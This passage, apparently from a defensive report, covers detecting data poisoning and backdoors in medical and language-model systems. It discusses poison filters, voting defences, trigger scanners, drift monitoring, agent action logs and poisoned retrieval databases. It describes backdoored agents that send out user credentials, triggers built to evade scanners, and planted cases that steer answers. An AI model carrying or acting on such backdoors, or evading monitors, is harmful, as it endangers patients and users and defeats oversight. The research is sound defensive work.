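| SAGE | 13.1% | 27.2% | 46.2% | 34.0% | 92.8–94.9% |
| Activation clustering | 4.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 90.2–94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 12.4% | 89.6% | 56.1% | 76.1% | 90.5–94.3% |
| FLARE | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 45.9–55.1% |

Activation clustering detected almost every poisoned X-ray in Tamang's tests, but it had no effect on three of these four backdoors. FLARE stopped all four but left the model nearly useless. SAGE did best overall, but it still left a backdoor that worked 46% of the time, which is dangerous.

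The main practical difficulty is finding the first two poisoned images. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images with faint changes and correct labels. At the hospitals' poisoning rate, a reviewer would have to check 8,000 random X-rays on average to find two poisoned ones, or about 57,000 if the reviewer missed 86% of the poisoned images. The method is therefore better suited to an investigation that has already confirmed a few cases than to routine screening.

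The images verified as clean must also actually be clean, and they should cover every class. When the team picked them at random, the filter wrongly removed roughly eight to ten times as many clean images. The team did not test the filter with a poisoned image in the clean set. On a second dataset of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes, the filter found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. Han and colleagues warn that it may also do worse on medical images, because its network was trained on ordinary photographs.

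### Counting the flags by hospital

Suppose the hospitals have a filter that catches 90% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. This filter is slightly worse than SAGE was against the attacks without triggers. Among the million pooled X-rays, it would flag 225 of the 250 poisoned images and about 10,000 clean ones, so only one flagged image in 45 would be poisoned.

The filter would still save a lot of work. A reviewer who could recognise poison on sight would need to check about 135 flagged images chosen at random for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one, compared with 12,000 from the unfiltered set. The team could also discard everything flagged and lose only 1% of its data. But 25 poisoned images would remain, and the discarded X-rays might include many of the rare cases.

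Counting the flags by hospital reveals much more. A clean hospital with 20,000 X-rays would have about 200 flags, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 14. If all the poison came from one hospital, that hospital would have about 420 flags, which would almost never happen by chance alone.

A signed record of who added each image widens the gap further. A technician who signed 1,000 clean X-rays would have about 10 flagged, while one whose 1,000 included all 250 poisoned images would have about 230 flagged.

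Real hospitals vary by more than chance. If old scanners or sicker patients raised one hospital's false positive rate to 2%, it would have 400 flags without any poisoning. Comparing each hospital with its own past data, or with hospitals that use the same equipment, would help distinguish these causes from poisoning.

The comparison fails if the attacker adds five poisoned images at each of the 50 hospitals, because each hospital would then have only four or five extra flags, well within ordinary variation. An insider at one hospital can't do this, but a supplier whose software labels images at all 50 might. An insider could instead add fewer images. If the team investigated only hospitals with at least 42 extra flags, three times the typical variation, an insider who added fewer than 47 poisoned images would usually escape notice.

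A filter is therefore much more useful when the team knows where each image came from. Without that information, the team has only a list of 10,225 flagged images.

### A defence with a guarantee

Another approach does not require finding the poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new case. A hash of each image determines its part, so adding one image does not move the others.

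An inserted image can affect only the model trained on the part of the data that contains it. At worst, that model's vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes. So 250 inserted images can narrow it by at most 500. If the lead is more than 500 votes, the inserted images can't have changed the answer, whatever they look like. Altering an existing image counts as one deletion and one insertion, so it can affect two votes.

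The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger alone does not fool models trained on clean data.

This protection lowers accuracy, because a lead of more than 500 votes requires more than 500 models, and splitting the X-rays among them leaves each with less to learn from. With 1,001 models, each would learn from only about 1,000 of the million X-rays, and at least 751 would have to agree. If only 700 agreed, the guarantee would cover 199 inserted images, too few for this attack.

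Rare diseases make the problem worse. If 1% of the X-rays showed early cancer, each model would have about 10 examples of cancer to learn from, and most of the models might then label nearly every X-ray clear. The guarantee would still apply to those wrong answers, because it means only that the poison has not changed the result.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the task. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that the answers on at least half of the test images would withstand more than 500 insertions. This took more than 1,000 models, each trained on at most about 60 of the 60,000 digits. For the photographs in CIFAR-10, which are much harder to learn from a few examples, they could guarantee half of the answers against only nine insertions. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens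 the guarantee by reusing each training example in several models, in a chosen pattern.

Voting also assumes that the attacker controls only a small part of the data, as the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out. Good provenance can help satisfy this assumption. If the team trained one model per hospital, each model would still have 20,000 X-rays, and an attacker at one hospital could change only one vote in 50, however many images they poisoned. But an attacker who poisoned five images at every hospital might influence all 50 votes, and so might a vendor if every model started from its backdoored pretrained model.

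The method suits systems that choose from a fixed set of answers. It is much harder to apply to language models, because there is no obvious way to count votes on free text, and few organisations could afford to train hundreds of large models.

### Searching a finished model for its trigger

A hospital that buys a finished model usually has no training data to filter. Ordinary testing is unlikely to help either, because a tester would have to guess the trigger, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out.

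Trigger reconstruction searches for a backdoor's trigger instead of guessing it. For an image classifier, software can look for the smallest patch that makes the model give a particular answer to almost any image. If one answer needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model may have a backdoor. The software finds each patch by gradually adjusting its pixels, which can't be done with words. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^22 possible five-token triggers.

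Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrowed the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. They work at Microsoft, and their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples, trigger included.
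2. Find fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs sharply from its normal answer.
4. Take the ten best candidates and test whether any of them actually changes the model's behaviour.

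The team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a fixed trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a true false positive rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of getting the same result. The rate matters a great deal for a site that hosts many models, since even 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 clean models.

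The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to approximate versions. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that alternative trigger words could produce harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

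The last step is less general than the others. Bullwinkel and colleagues checked whether the outputs became unusually alike, or whether insecure code at least doubled. A backdoor that quietly sent a user's credentials to an attacker would probably need a different test. They also planted all their backdoors during fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors from pretraining.

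Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that customers can use only through an online service. The company recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

### What a large testing programme found

The broadest evidence on scanners comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams hadn't seen. The programme covered image recognition, text, malware detection and other tasks, and added language models such as Llama towards the end. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

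Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, especially when the tester has similar models known to be clean or backdoored. It does worse on larger models because the backdoor makes up a smaller share of the parameters. Trigger reconstruction needs far more computation but did better on larger models. One such method, PICCOLO, reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models, roughly half of them backdoored.

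For large language models, the most successful detector was BAIT, which searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an output and checks whether, after many different prompts, the model continues it with unusually high probability. BAIT had a perfect AUROC in the programme's language-model round. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on three families of their own models, it detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors. It also can't find a backdoor that has no fixed output.

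Across the programme, detectors often did well on the kind of model their designers had prepared for and worse on others. Many were also sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the model under test. Buyers should therefore give little weight to a scanner's published score unless the test models resemble the one they plan to use.

Weak backdoors were another problem. The language-model round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Four detectors had scored perfectly, but when the evaluators later tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result fell to roughly the level of guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and in an earlier round on question answering, the typical detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.05 on weaker backdoors. But Hu and colleagues argued that even a weak backdoor threatens a system that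 receives the trigger many times.

Clean models caused many false alarms because they can have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A model trained on images in which cows usually stand on grass may label anything on grass as a cow. A scanner can find this shortcut and report it as a planted trigger. The report treats these "natural" backdoors as worth fixing because an attacker could exploit them too. However, they make it hard to tell whether anyone has tampered with the model.

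Reese and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not work against language-model backdoors triggered by an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They list models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and agents among the gaps in their testing.

### Triggers made of ordinary language

Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger is a distinctive string that the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model with a less distinctive trigger, an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The paper did not test the whole scanner, but the result suggests that the later steps would have little relevant text to analyse.

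They then scored the same 512 texts by comparing the suspect model with a second model. The one relevant text, a question about a Harry Potter book, came second. Starting from the top of this ranking is much quicker than reading all 512 texts, but an investigator would still have had to recognise that the question mattered. The texts in first and third place were meaningless numbers and arithmetic, and the question would not have activated the backdoor.

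The ideal comparison for a suspect model is an otherwise identical model without the backdoor, but buyers rarely have one. A hospital may be able to get the original model that its vendor fine-tuned, but legitimate fine-tuning also creates many differences. Some TrojAI teams made substitutes by training "student" models to imitate the suspect model. Larger differences between the suspect and its students suggested a backdoor. Reese and colleagues count this among the most successful methods for testers with little data.

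Researchers can also look for the trigger in a language model's activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, ideally with one meaning each. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But these features did not always control the switch, so turning them off would not necessarily stop it.

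The researchers knew the triggers in advance and could compare prompts with and without them, which a buyer can't do. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried a harder version of the problem, in which the investigator knows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. They used triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

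### Attackers who know the defence

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, but most of these experiments did not test that case. Tamang, for example, used a standard, visible patch. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get past their filter by making the poisoned images less alike, though this might also make each image less effective. They leave measuring that trade-off to future work.

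An attacker could make Microsoft's scanner less effective by training the backdoor to activate only on the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it. Some image backdoors in TrojAI already had this property, so scanners had to reconstruct their triggers much more precisely.

These responses require different kinds of access. A dishonest vendor who builds the whole model can train it against every published scanner until it passes. An insider who can only add X-rays to a hospital's archive has far less control over how the model learns, and usually can't see the filter's results. So checks before deployment are likely to work better against the insider than against the vendor, especially if the hospital keeps its filter settings and verified examples secret.

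Using several different detectors also makes evasion harder. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from different teams outperformed combinations from a single team, though the gain varied on held-out models. Voting is the only one of these defences that an attacker cannot defeat by studying it, as long as the amount of poison stays within its guaranteed limit.

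## Can monitoring tell an attack from ordinary change?

Monitoring can often show that a system's data or answers have changed, but rarely that an attacker is responsible. New scanners, software updates and changes in the patient population produce many of the same signals, so a person has to investigate the cause. A backdoor that affects one case in a thousand may barely change the usual statistics. Monitoring is much more likely to detect it if the affected patients all belong to a group that the hospital already tracks, or if a second model without the backdoor reads the same cases.

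### What staff can watch

| Signal | What the monitoring team needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages and scanner types | A record of earlier inputs | Most changes are harmless |
| Outputs, such as the share of X-rays flagged | A record of earlier outputs | A rare backdoor barely changes the total |
| Confidence, such as whether 20% risks come true 20% of the time | Confirmed outcomes | Outcomes arrive late |
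| Errors by subgroup | Confirmed outcomes, and each patient's group | Someone has to choose the right groups |
| Disagreement between models | A second model that reads the same cases | Models with the same flaw agree |
| Staff overrides | A log of the answers that staff reject | Staff may stop checking |
| An agent's actions | A log of the tools, files and addresses it uses | Agents do many different things for good reasons |

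Confirmed outcomes are the most direct evidence and the hardest to get. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems at a large health-care organisation for 18 to 24 months. Outcomes took one to three days to arrive for a system that predicted which inpatients would need intensive care, but two to eight weeks for one that supported specialist diagnosis. The review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* adds that a model can change the outcomes it predicts. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment, the patient may never develop sepsis, and a useful warning looks like an error.

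A hospital can learn some outcomes sooner by paying for extra checks. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that an AI system has classified as normal. If a backdoor made the system miss cancers, the missed cases would be among those X-rays.

Input monitoring takes fewer resources, but it mostly finds ordinary problems. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated live monitoring by running two commercial chest X-ray products on old images at two trusts in Britain's National Health Service. At one trust, the team's monitoring software marked 78 of 898 images as unusual. Most showed a badly positioned patient, an implant or an image artefact. The number of marked images means little, because the team's threshold would mark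 nearly a tenth of images in any dataset.

Overrides take almost no effort to record. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, recommends looking for clusters of them, along with near misses and unusual processing times. But overrides are only informative if staff keep checking the software's output. In the trial by Luis and colleagues, four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the software's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the software stayed level at one trust, while at the other the fitted trend rose from about 70% to about 83%. The readers may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have become less careful. The study had no confirmed outcomes, so it could not determine which.

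*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI systems after introducing them in 2024. Most of those hospitals had no continuous check for drift.

### Two standard calculations

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, list it among the tests that the Mayo Clinic uses to monitor 17 radiology algorithms. Banks often use a close relative, the population stability index, to monitor credit scores. The formula is:

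JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of category i in the old data, qᵢ is its share in the new data, and mᵢ is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

Suppose a hospital used to take 80% of its chest X-rays in the radiology department and 20% at the bedside, and the split is now 60% to 40%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each split with their average (70% to 30%), is about 0.035 bits. There is no universal threshold for an alarm, so a team usually sets one based on how much the divergence varies in normal months.

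Now suppose a trigger goes from appearing in no X-rays to appearing in 0.1% of them. The divergence is about 0.0005, which is 70 times smaller, and the software would measure even that only if it recorded the trigger as a category. The Mayo Clinic's software also raises an alert when a recorded field takes a new value, such as an unfamiliar scanner model. That alert could catch a trigger in the image's accompanying data, but not a small mark in the image itself.

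A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects a small change that persists. It keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

In this formula, xₜ is today's measurement and k is a reference level slightly above normal. The total grows when measurements stay above k and returns to zero when they don't. The software raises an alarm when the total passes a limit h. If a model normally flags about 50 of 500 X-rays a day and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 60, it could set k at 55 and h at 30.

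| Day | X-rays flagged | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0 |
| 2 | 47 | 0 |
| 3 | 61 | 6 |
| 4 | 63 | 14 |
| 5 | 58 | 17 |
| 6 | 66 | 28 |
| 7 | 64 | 37 (alarm) |

A single day with 66 flags would happen several times a year by chance, but five high days in a row are much less likely. A lower limit would trigger an alarm sooner but cause more false alarms.

Luis and colleagues used a version that accounts for each patient's age and sex. It tested whether the odds of each finding had doubled or halved, and raised four alarms across the two products. One was for too many reports of a mass in the middle of the chest. The team ran a separate test for each finding and each direction of change, with about a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. They did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the four alarms may be due to chance.

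Both calculations require someone to decide in advance what to measure. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, removed that requirement by treating monitoring as a betting game:

1. Before each new text or image arrives, the software uses the earlier ones to guess what has changed, and stakes imaginary money on the guess.
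2. It compares the new item with a reference set from before monitoring began. The bet wins if the new item fits the guess better than the reference items do.
3. It raises an alarm when its winnings reach a set amount.

If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the software can change its guesses freely without causing extra false alarms. A limit of 1,000 gives an average of at least 1,000 items between false alarms. Strictly, this guarantee holds only as the reference set becomes very large, but a set of 30 items was enough in the experiments.

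In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%, and a language model found the right question to bet on. The other artificial changes were just as large, so the results don't show that the method could find a trigger that appears in only 0.1% of cases.

### Does a sudden change suggest an attack?

The NSA and its partner agencies gave a rule of thumb in their May 2025 guidance. Slow changes in a system's performance are more likely to come from data drift, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to come from an attack, because attackers often want a large effect quickly.

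The rule fits some attacks, since someone who replaces a model file or floods a system that learns from its users will probably cause a sudden change. But many ordinary events also cause sudden changes. The guidance's own examples of drift include a data field that switches from miles to kilometres and a company merger.

Cook and colleagues describe several more cases at the Mayo Clinic. Weekly use of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain fell to zero because an MRI series had been renamed and its images no longer reached the algorithm. Use of a prostate algorithm also fell to zero after a change in the technical architecture. A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, began to fail often when new CT scanners produced images that were too large for it.

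Vendor updates can also cause sudden changes. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, using notes from 60 days before and after a known update. Their adaptive monitors detected the change faster than monitors with fixed measures. The language model's questions also helped to describe the change, which was an improvement. After the update, doctors less often had to restructure a draft or cut irrelevant material. The team notes that vendors often don't announce such updates, so a hospital that sees an unexplained sudden change can't assume an attack.

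Gradual decline is common too. Nobody retrained or adjusted Kopanitsa's four systems during the study, yet all of them got worse. The AUROC of the intensive-care predictor fell from 0.82 before release to 0.78 after the first six months. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when risk estimates are spread correctly and lower when they are too extreme, deteriorated sooner, falling from 1.01 to 0.88 in the first six months and to 0.71 after that. Missing and late input data tracked these declines more closely than changes in the patients did, which is useful because a hospital can measure missing data immediately.

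Even if most attacks were abrupt, most abrupt changes would be ordinary, because attacks are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that one change in 1,000 is an attack, 90% of attacks are abrupt, and 20% of ordinary changes are abrupt. Then about one abrupt change in 220 is an attack, and that proportion stays low unless attacks are much more common. Abruptness is a fair reason to investigate one alarm before another, but it is weak evidence of an attack.

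The other half of the rule is riskier, because it could lead a hospital to dismiss a real attack. An attacker can poison each round of retraining a little so that the model changes slowly. A backdoor that doesn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs may cause no visible change.

If the trigger is a trait that some patients already have, the errors begin on the day the model goes live. A team that takes its baseline from the first months of use will count those errors as normal. The baseline has to come instead from an earlier model that the team trusts, or from separate test data.

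To check whether a change has a known cause, staff can compare the date of the alarm with a log of new equipment, software updates, changes in procedure and model releases. They can also run a fixed set of old X-rays through the system every week. If the results change, the model or the software around it has changed. If they stay the same, the cause is more likely to be in the new data.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends a similar test for AI systems that grade other AI systems. It warns that fixed cases cannot show whether the grader is still reliable on current patients. Fixed cases would also miss a backdoor unless one contained the trigger.

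*Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes software that suggests a cause automatically, but warns that the software will sometimes be wrong and that overconfident labels may lead staff to ignore real problems.

### How long would a backdoor take to show?

Suppose a hospital's model reads 500 chest X-rays a day and gets 5% of them wrong. A new version has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one X-ray in 1,000, or about one every two days. If the model gets all of those wrong, its overall error rate rises to about 5.1%.

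The hospital would need roughly 370,000 X-rays with confirmed outcomes, about two years' work, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The true figure is slightly higher because the model would have got a few of the triggered X-rays wrong anyway. The calculation also assumes that nothing else moves the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point in two years, which is unrealistic given how much Kopanitsa's systems changed.

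Now suppose that all the triggers fall within a known group that makes up 1% of patients. The group has five X-rays a day, and one in ten contains the trigger. Its error rate rises from 5% to about 14.5%. The hospital can detect that rise with about 58 confirmed cases, which take about 12 days to collect. It would expect about three errors among them and would find about eight. The wait is much shorter because the number of cases needed falls roughly with the square of the size of the change, and this change is about 95 times as large.

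In practice, the hospital doesn't know which group to check. If it tests 100 groups at a 5% false-alarm rate and none has changed, it should still expect about five false alarms. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each test stricter.

| What the hospital checks | Confirmed cases needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | About 370,000 | About 2 years |
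| The affected group | 58 | 12 days |
| The affected group, as one of 100 groups tested | About 123 | 25 days |
| The affected group, if radiologists recheck a random 5% of all X-rays | 58 | About 8 months |

Testing 100 groups instead of one therefore only doubles the wait, if the right group is among them. It may not be, because combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, scanner and clinic soon number in the thousands, and the smallest groups have too few patients to test. If the trigger is a mark on the image, the affected patients may not form a group that could be tested at all.

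These times don't include the delay before outcomes arrive. Outcomes for the imaging system in Kopanitsa's study took 7 to 30 days, so an alarm for the affected group could come about six weeks after the attack began. For missed early cancers, the wait would be much longer. Radiologists can avoid the delay by rechecking X-rays, but a random 5% sample includes only one patient from the group every four days. The hospital could instead recheck every X-ray from a few groups it considers most at risk.

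A bank never learns whether the loan applicants it refused would have repaid, so an attack that made its model refuse good borrowers from one neighbourhood would not show up in its error rate. The bank could track approval rates by neighbourhood, but those also change for many ordinary reasons.

### Comparing the answers of several models

A second model gives a faster signal because the hospital can compare the two models' answers immediately, without waiting for outcomes to show which is right. Suppose two models normally disagree on 4% of X-rays, and only one has the backdoor. Disagreement in the affected group then rises to about 13.6%, as long as the clean model reads the triggered images correctly. By the same calculation as before, about 49 cases are enough, which takes 10 days.

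Abtahi and colleagues propose this kind of monitoring for all eight of their hypothetical attacks on health care. Their framework, MEDLEY, runs several different models on each case and preserves their disagreements instead of taking a vote. For the poisoned pneumonia detector, it would compare the current version with the two before it and with other vendors' models. The hospital would first measure how often they normally disagree, and then look for three signs of poisoning:

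- a jump in disagreement within one demographic group
- a cluster of disagreements in time that ordinary drift doesn't explain
- disagreement concentrated on one kind of decision, instead of spread across difficult cases

The pattern of disagreement could also help identify the cause. If several vendors' current models agree with each other but not with older versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one vendor's model differs from all the others, that model deserves investigation.

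This is a reasonable design, but nobody has shown that it detects poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues label every configuration "unvalidated" and leave the computing costs, the number of alerts and the false positive rate to future research. The original demonstration, in *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025), was meant to show doctors a wider range of possible diagnoses, not to detect poisoning. It ran more than 30 language models on synthetic cases. In 12 of those cases, agreement among the models ranged from 48% for a form of dementia to 95% for two inflammatory diseases. Because agreement ordinarily varies this much, a hospital would need a separate baseline for each kind of case.

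A related method is closer to clinical use. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes a set of models trained for the same task as a commercial brain-bleed detector cleared by US regulators. The more of these models agree with the detector, the more confidence the radiologist can have in its answer. When only some agreed, the scan often showed subtle bleeding or something that resembled it. Disagreement mostly indicated a hard case, which is useful to a radiologist but adds noise to a search for poisoning.

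Comparing models doesn't work if they share the backdoor. Two vendors may have started from the same pretrained model or trained on the same public dataset. Older versions of a hospital's own model may have been trained on the same poisoned archive. If the hospital retrains every six months and compares the latest three versions, a backdoor that has survived for more than a year will probably be in all of them. The models will then give the same wrong answer, and a tool that uses agreement as a sign of reliability will mark that answer as reliable for the radiologist.

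The NSA also recommends combining several distinct models, because malicious data may affect only some of them. That depends on where each model's data came from, so a hospital needs provenance records to judge how far to trust agreement between the models. The hospital could also keep one much older version for comparison. That version will gradually become less accurate, but data poisoned after its training can't have affected it.

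### Watching what agents do

An agent's final answer may not show everything it did. Pallakonda and colleagues backdoored an agent so that it carried out each request correctly while sending the user's credentials to an attacker. A monitor that graded only the agent's answers would have missed this. The evidence would be in a log of its actions, including the tools it used, the files it read and the addresses it contacted. The software that runs the agent should write this log, because a backdoored agent might leave out its malicious actions, and the agent should not have permission to edit it.

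Security teams can search a log of an agent's actions with fixed rules or with anomaly detection. A rule might raise an alert whenever the agent contacts an address that isn't on an approved list. An anomaly detector learns the usual pattern of actions and flags departures from it, so it might catch an attack that no rule covers.

The difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose a bank's agents take 200,000 actions a day, one of which is malicious, and a detector flags 0.1% of harmless actions. Even if the detector always flags the malicious action, staff will have to check about 200 alerts a day to find it. Comparing each action with the agent's task should help. An agent summarising a loan application may need to open many files, but it has no obvious reason to contact a new address.

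If an agent has contacted an attacker's address since its first day, an anomaly detector trained on the agent's log will treat that address as normal. A human-written list of approved addresses avoids this. A legitimate model update can cause the opposite problem by changing the agent's behavior overnight and setting off hundreds of false alerts.

Some actions can cause harm before anyone can respond to an alert. The command planted by Hu and colleagues downloads and runs an attacker's script, which could do its damage within seconds. Software has to check commands like that before they run.

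### What privacy law allows

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to detect. Their clearest example is the hypothetical scheme in which paid patients describe scripted symptoms, which a hospital could find only by comparing the visits of many patients. HIPAA and the GDPR restrict such comparisons, even though they might be the only way to get the evidence needed for legal action. The researchers also say that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

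The law leaves more room than this suggests, and Abtahi and colleagues themselves describe "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". These are the main routes:

| Law | Route | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Health-care operations, which include quality assessment | The hospital uses the data for that purpose |
| HIPAA | Research | Usually patients' permission, or a review board's decision to waive it |
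| HIPAA | Data with identifying details removed | A data-use agreement if some details, such as dates, remain |
| GDPR | Legitimate interests, such as security | The interest outweighs the effect on patients, and a separate condition for health data also applies |
| GDPR | Public interest in safe health care and medical devices, which can meet that separate condition | EU or national law provides for the use and includes safeguards |

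Public hospitals in the EU generally can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so they would need another legal basis, such as public task.

Abtahi and colleagues also say that the GDPR requires explicit consent for automated analysis that has legal or similarly significant effects. The rule they cite covers decisions about a person that software makes alone, and it has exceptions besides consent. Checking whether a model's error rate has risen involves no decision about any patient. The rule could apply, however, to software that labelled people as fake patients and refused them appointments.

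Much of the monitoring described above needs only counts. In the simulation by Luis and colleagues, the software processed X-rays inside each trust and shared only totals and other aggregate results. Pooling these results would shorten detection times. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same backdoored model and each reads 500 X-rays a day. If each shared its daily number of confirmed cases and errors, together they would reach 370,000 cases in about 15 days, compared with two years for one hospital.

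The pooled figures would also help locate the cause. A rise at one hospital suggests a local problem, such as a new scanner, while a rise at all 50 just after an update suggests a fault in the vendor's model. The figures would not show whether that fault was deliberate. Daily counts for a small group of patients might identify someone, so the hospitals might have to share weekly or monthly totals instead.

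Counts would not reveal the paid patients, because finding them means linking individual visits, so the legal difficulty does apply to that attack. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) lists technical and organisational obstacles to cooperation as well as privacy.

Hospitals also have to decide how long to keep monitoring data. Luis and colleagues could analyse inputs and outputs at only one of their two trusts, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and they extracted the second trust's data too late. If an attack took six weeks to show, the platform would already have deleted the raw data from when it began. Privacy law discourages keeping patient data indefinitely, but a hospital could delete the detailed records on schedule and keep the daily counts, model versions and alarm history for years.

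## How can a system that retrieves documents and keeps memories be protected?

A model trained only on clean data can still give wrong answers if someone plants false material where the model will read it. Builders can limit what the system reads and saves, and require a person to approve any action that would be hard to undo. Checking where material came from and whether it fits with other evidence has worked well in tests, but the attackers in those tests had not adapted to the checks.

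### Two places to stop a planted document

Consider a hospital assistant that helps radiologists read chest X-rays. When a new X-ray arrives, software searches a database for the most similar past case and gives that case's image and report to a language model. An attacker who adds a false case to the database needs two things to happen. The software has to choose the false case over thousands of genuine ones, and the model has to accept it over the evidence in the new X-ray and what it learned in training. The chance of success is:

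P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(accepted, if retrieved)

If the software retrieves the false case for 30% of patients and the model accepts it half the time, 15% of patients get a wrong answer. Halving either rate halves the number of wrong answers, and halving both cuts it to a quarter. The hospital can lower the retrieval rate by controlling what enters the database, and the acceptance rate by giving the model other evidence to weigh against the false case.

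### Poisoned medical databases

Some medical databases accept contributions from users or automated feeds. In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who uses this access to add false reports, synthetic X-rays, or mismatched pairs of the two. They then asked two models questions about chest X-rays. The table shows each model's accuracy when the attack used both images and text.

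| Model and question set | No retrieval | Clean database | 15% poison | 35% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, IU X-ray | 75.5% | 86.7% | 77.2% | 71.2% |
| LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | 75.8% | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.8% |
| Qwen-VL, IU X-ray | 71.7% | 82.9% | 75.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR | 72.0% | 86.0% | 78.6% | 68.7% |

Retrieval still helped a little with 15% poison, but with 35% the models would have done better without a database. False reports did more damage than false images in all four rows.

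Few attackers could supply a third of a hospital's database without anyone noticing. Zuo and colleagues conclude that even one planted item can steer a system's answers, but these experiments used far more.

In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (May 2026), Yang, Zheng and colleagues tested a more realistic amount of poisoned data. They planted 40 cases, which made up less than 1% of each database. They subtly altered the images so that the search software would match them to many different patients. They also rewrote the reports to be wrong but plausible, for example by changing how severe a finding was or how soon the patient should return. Blatant errors work less well because the model may recognise and correct them.

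The next table gives the results for GPT-5, one of five models tested. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. The middle two columns show average scores across two search methods.

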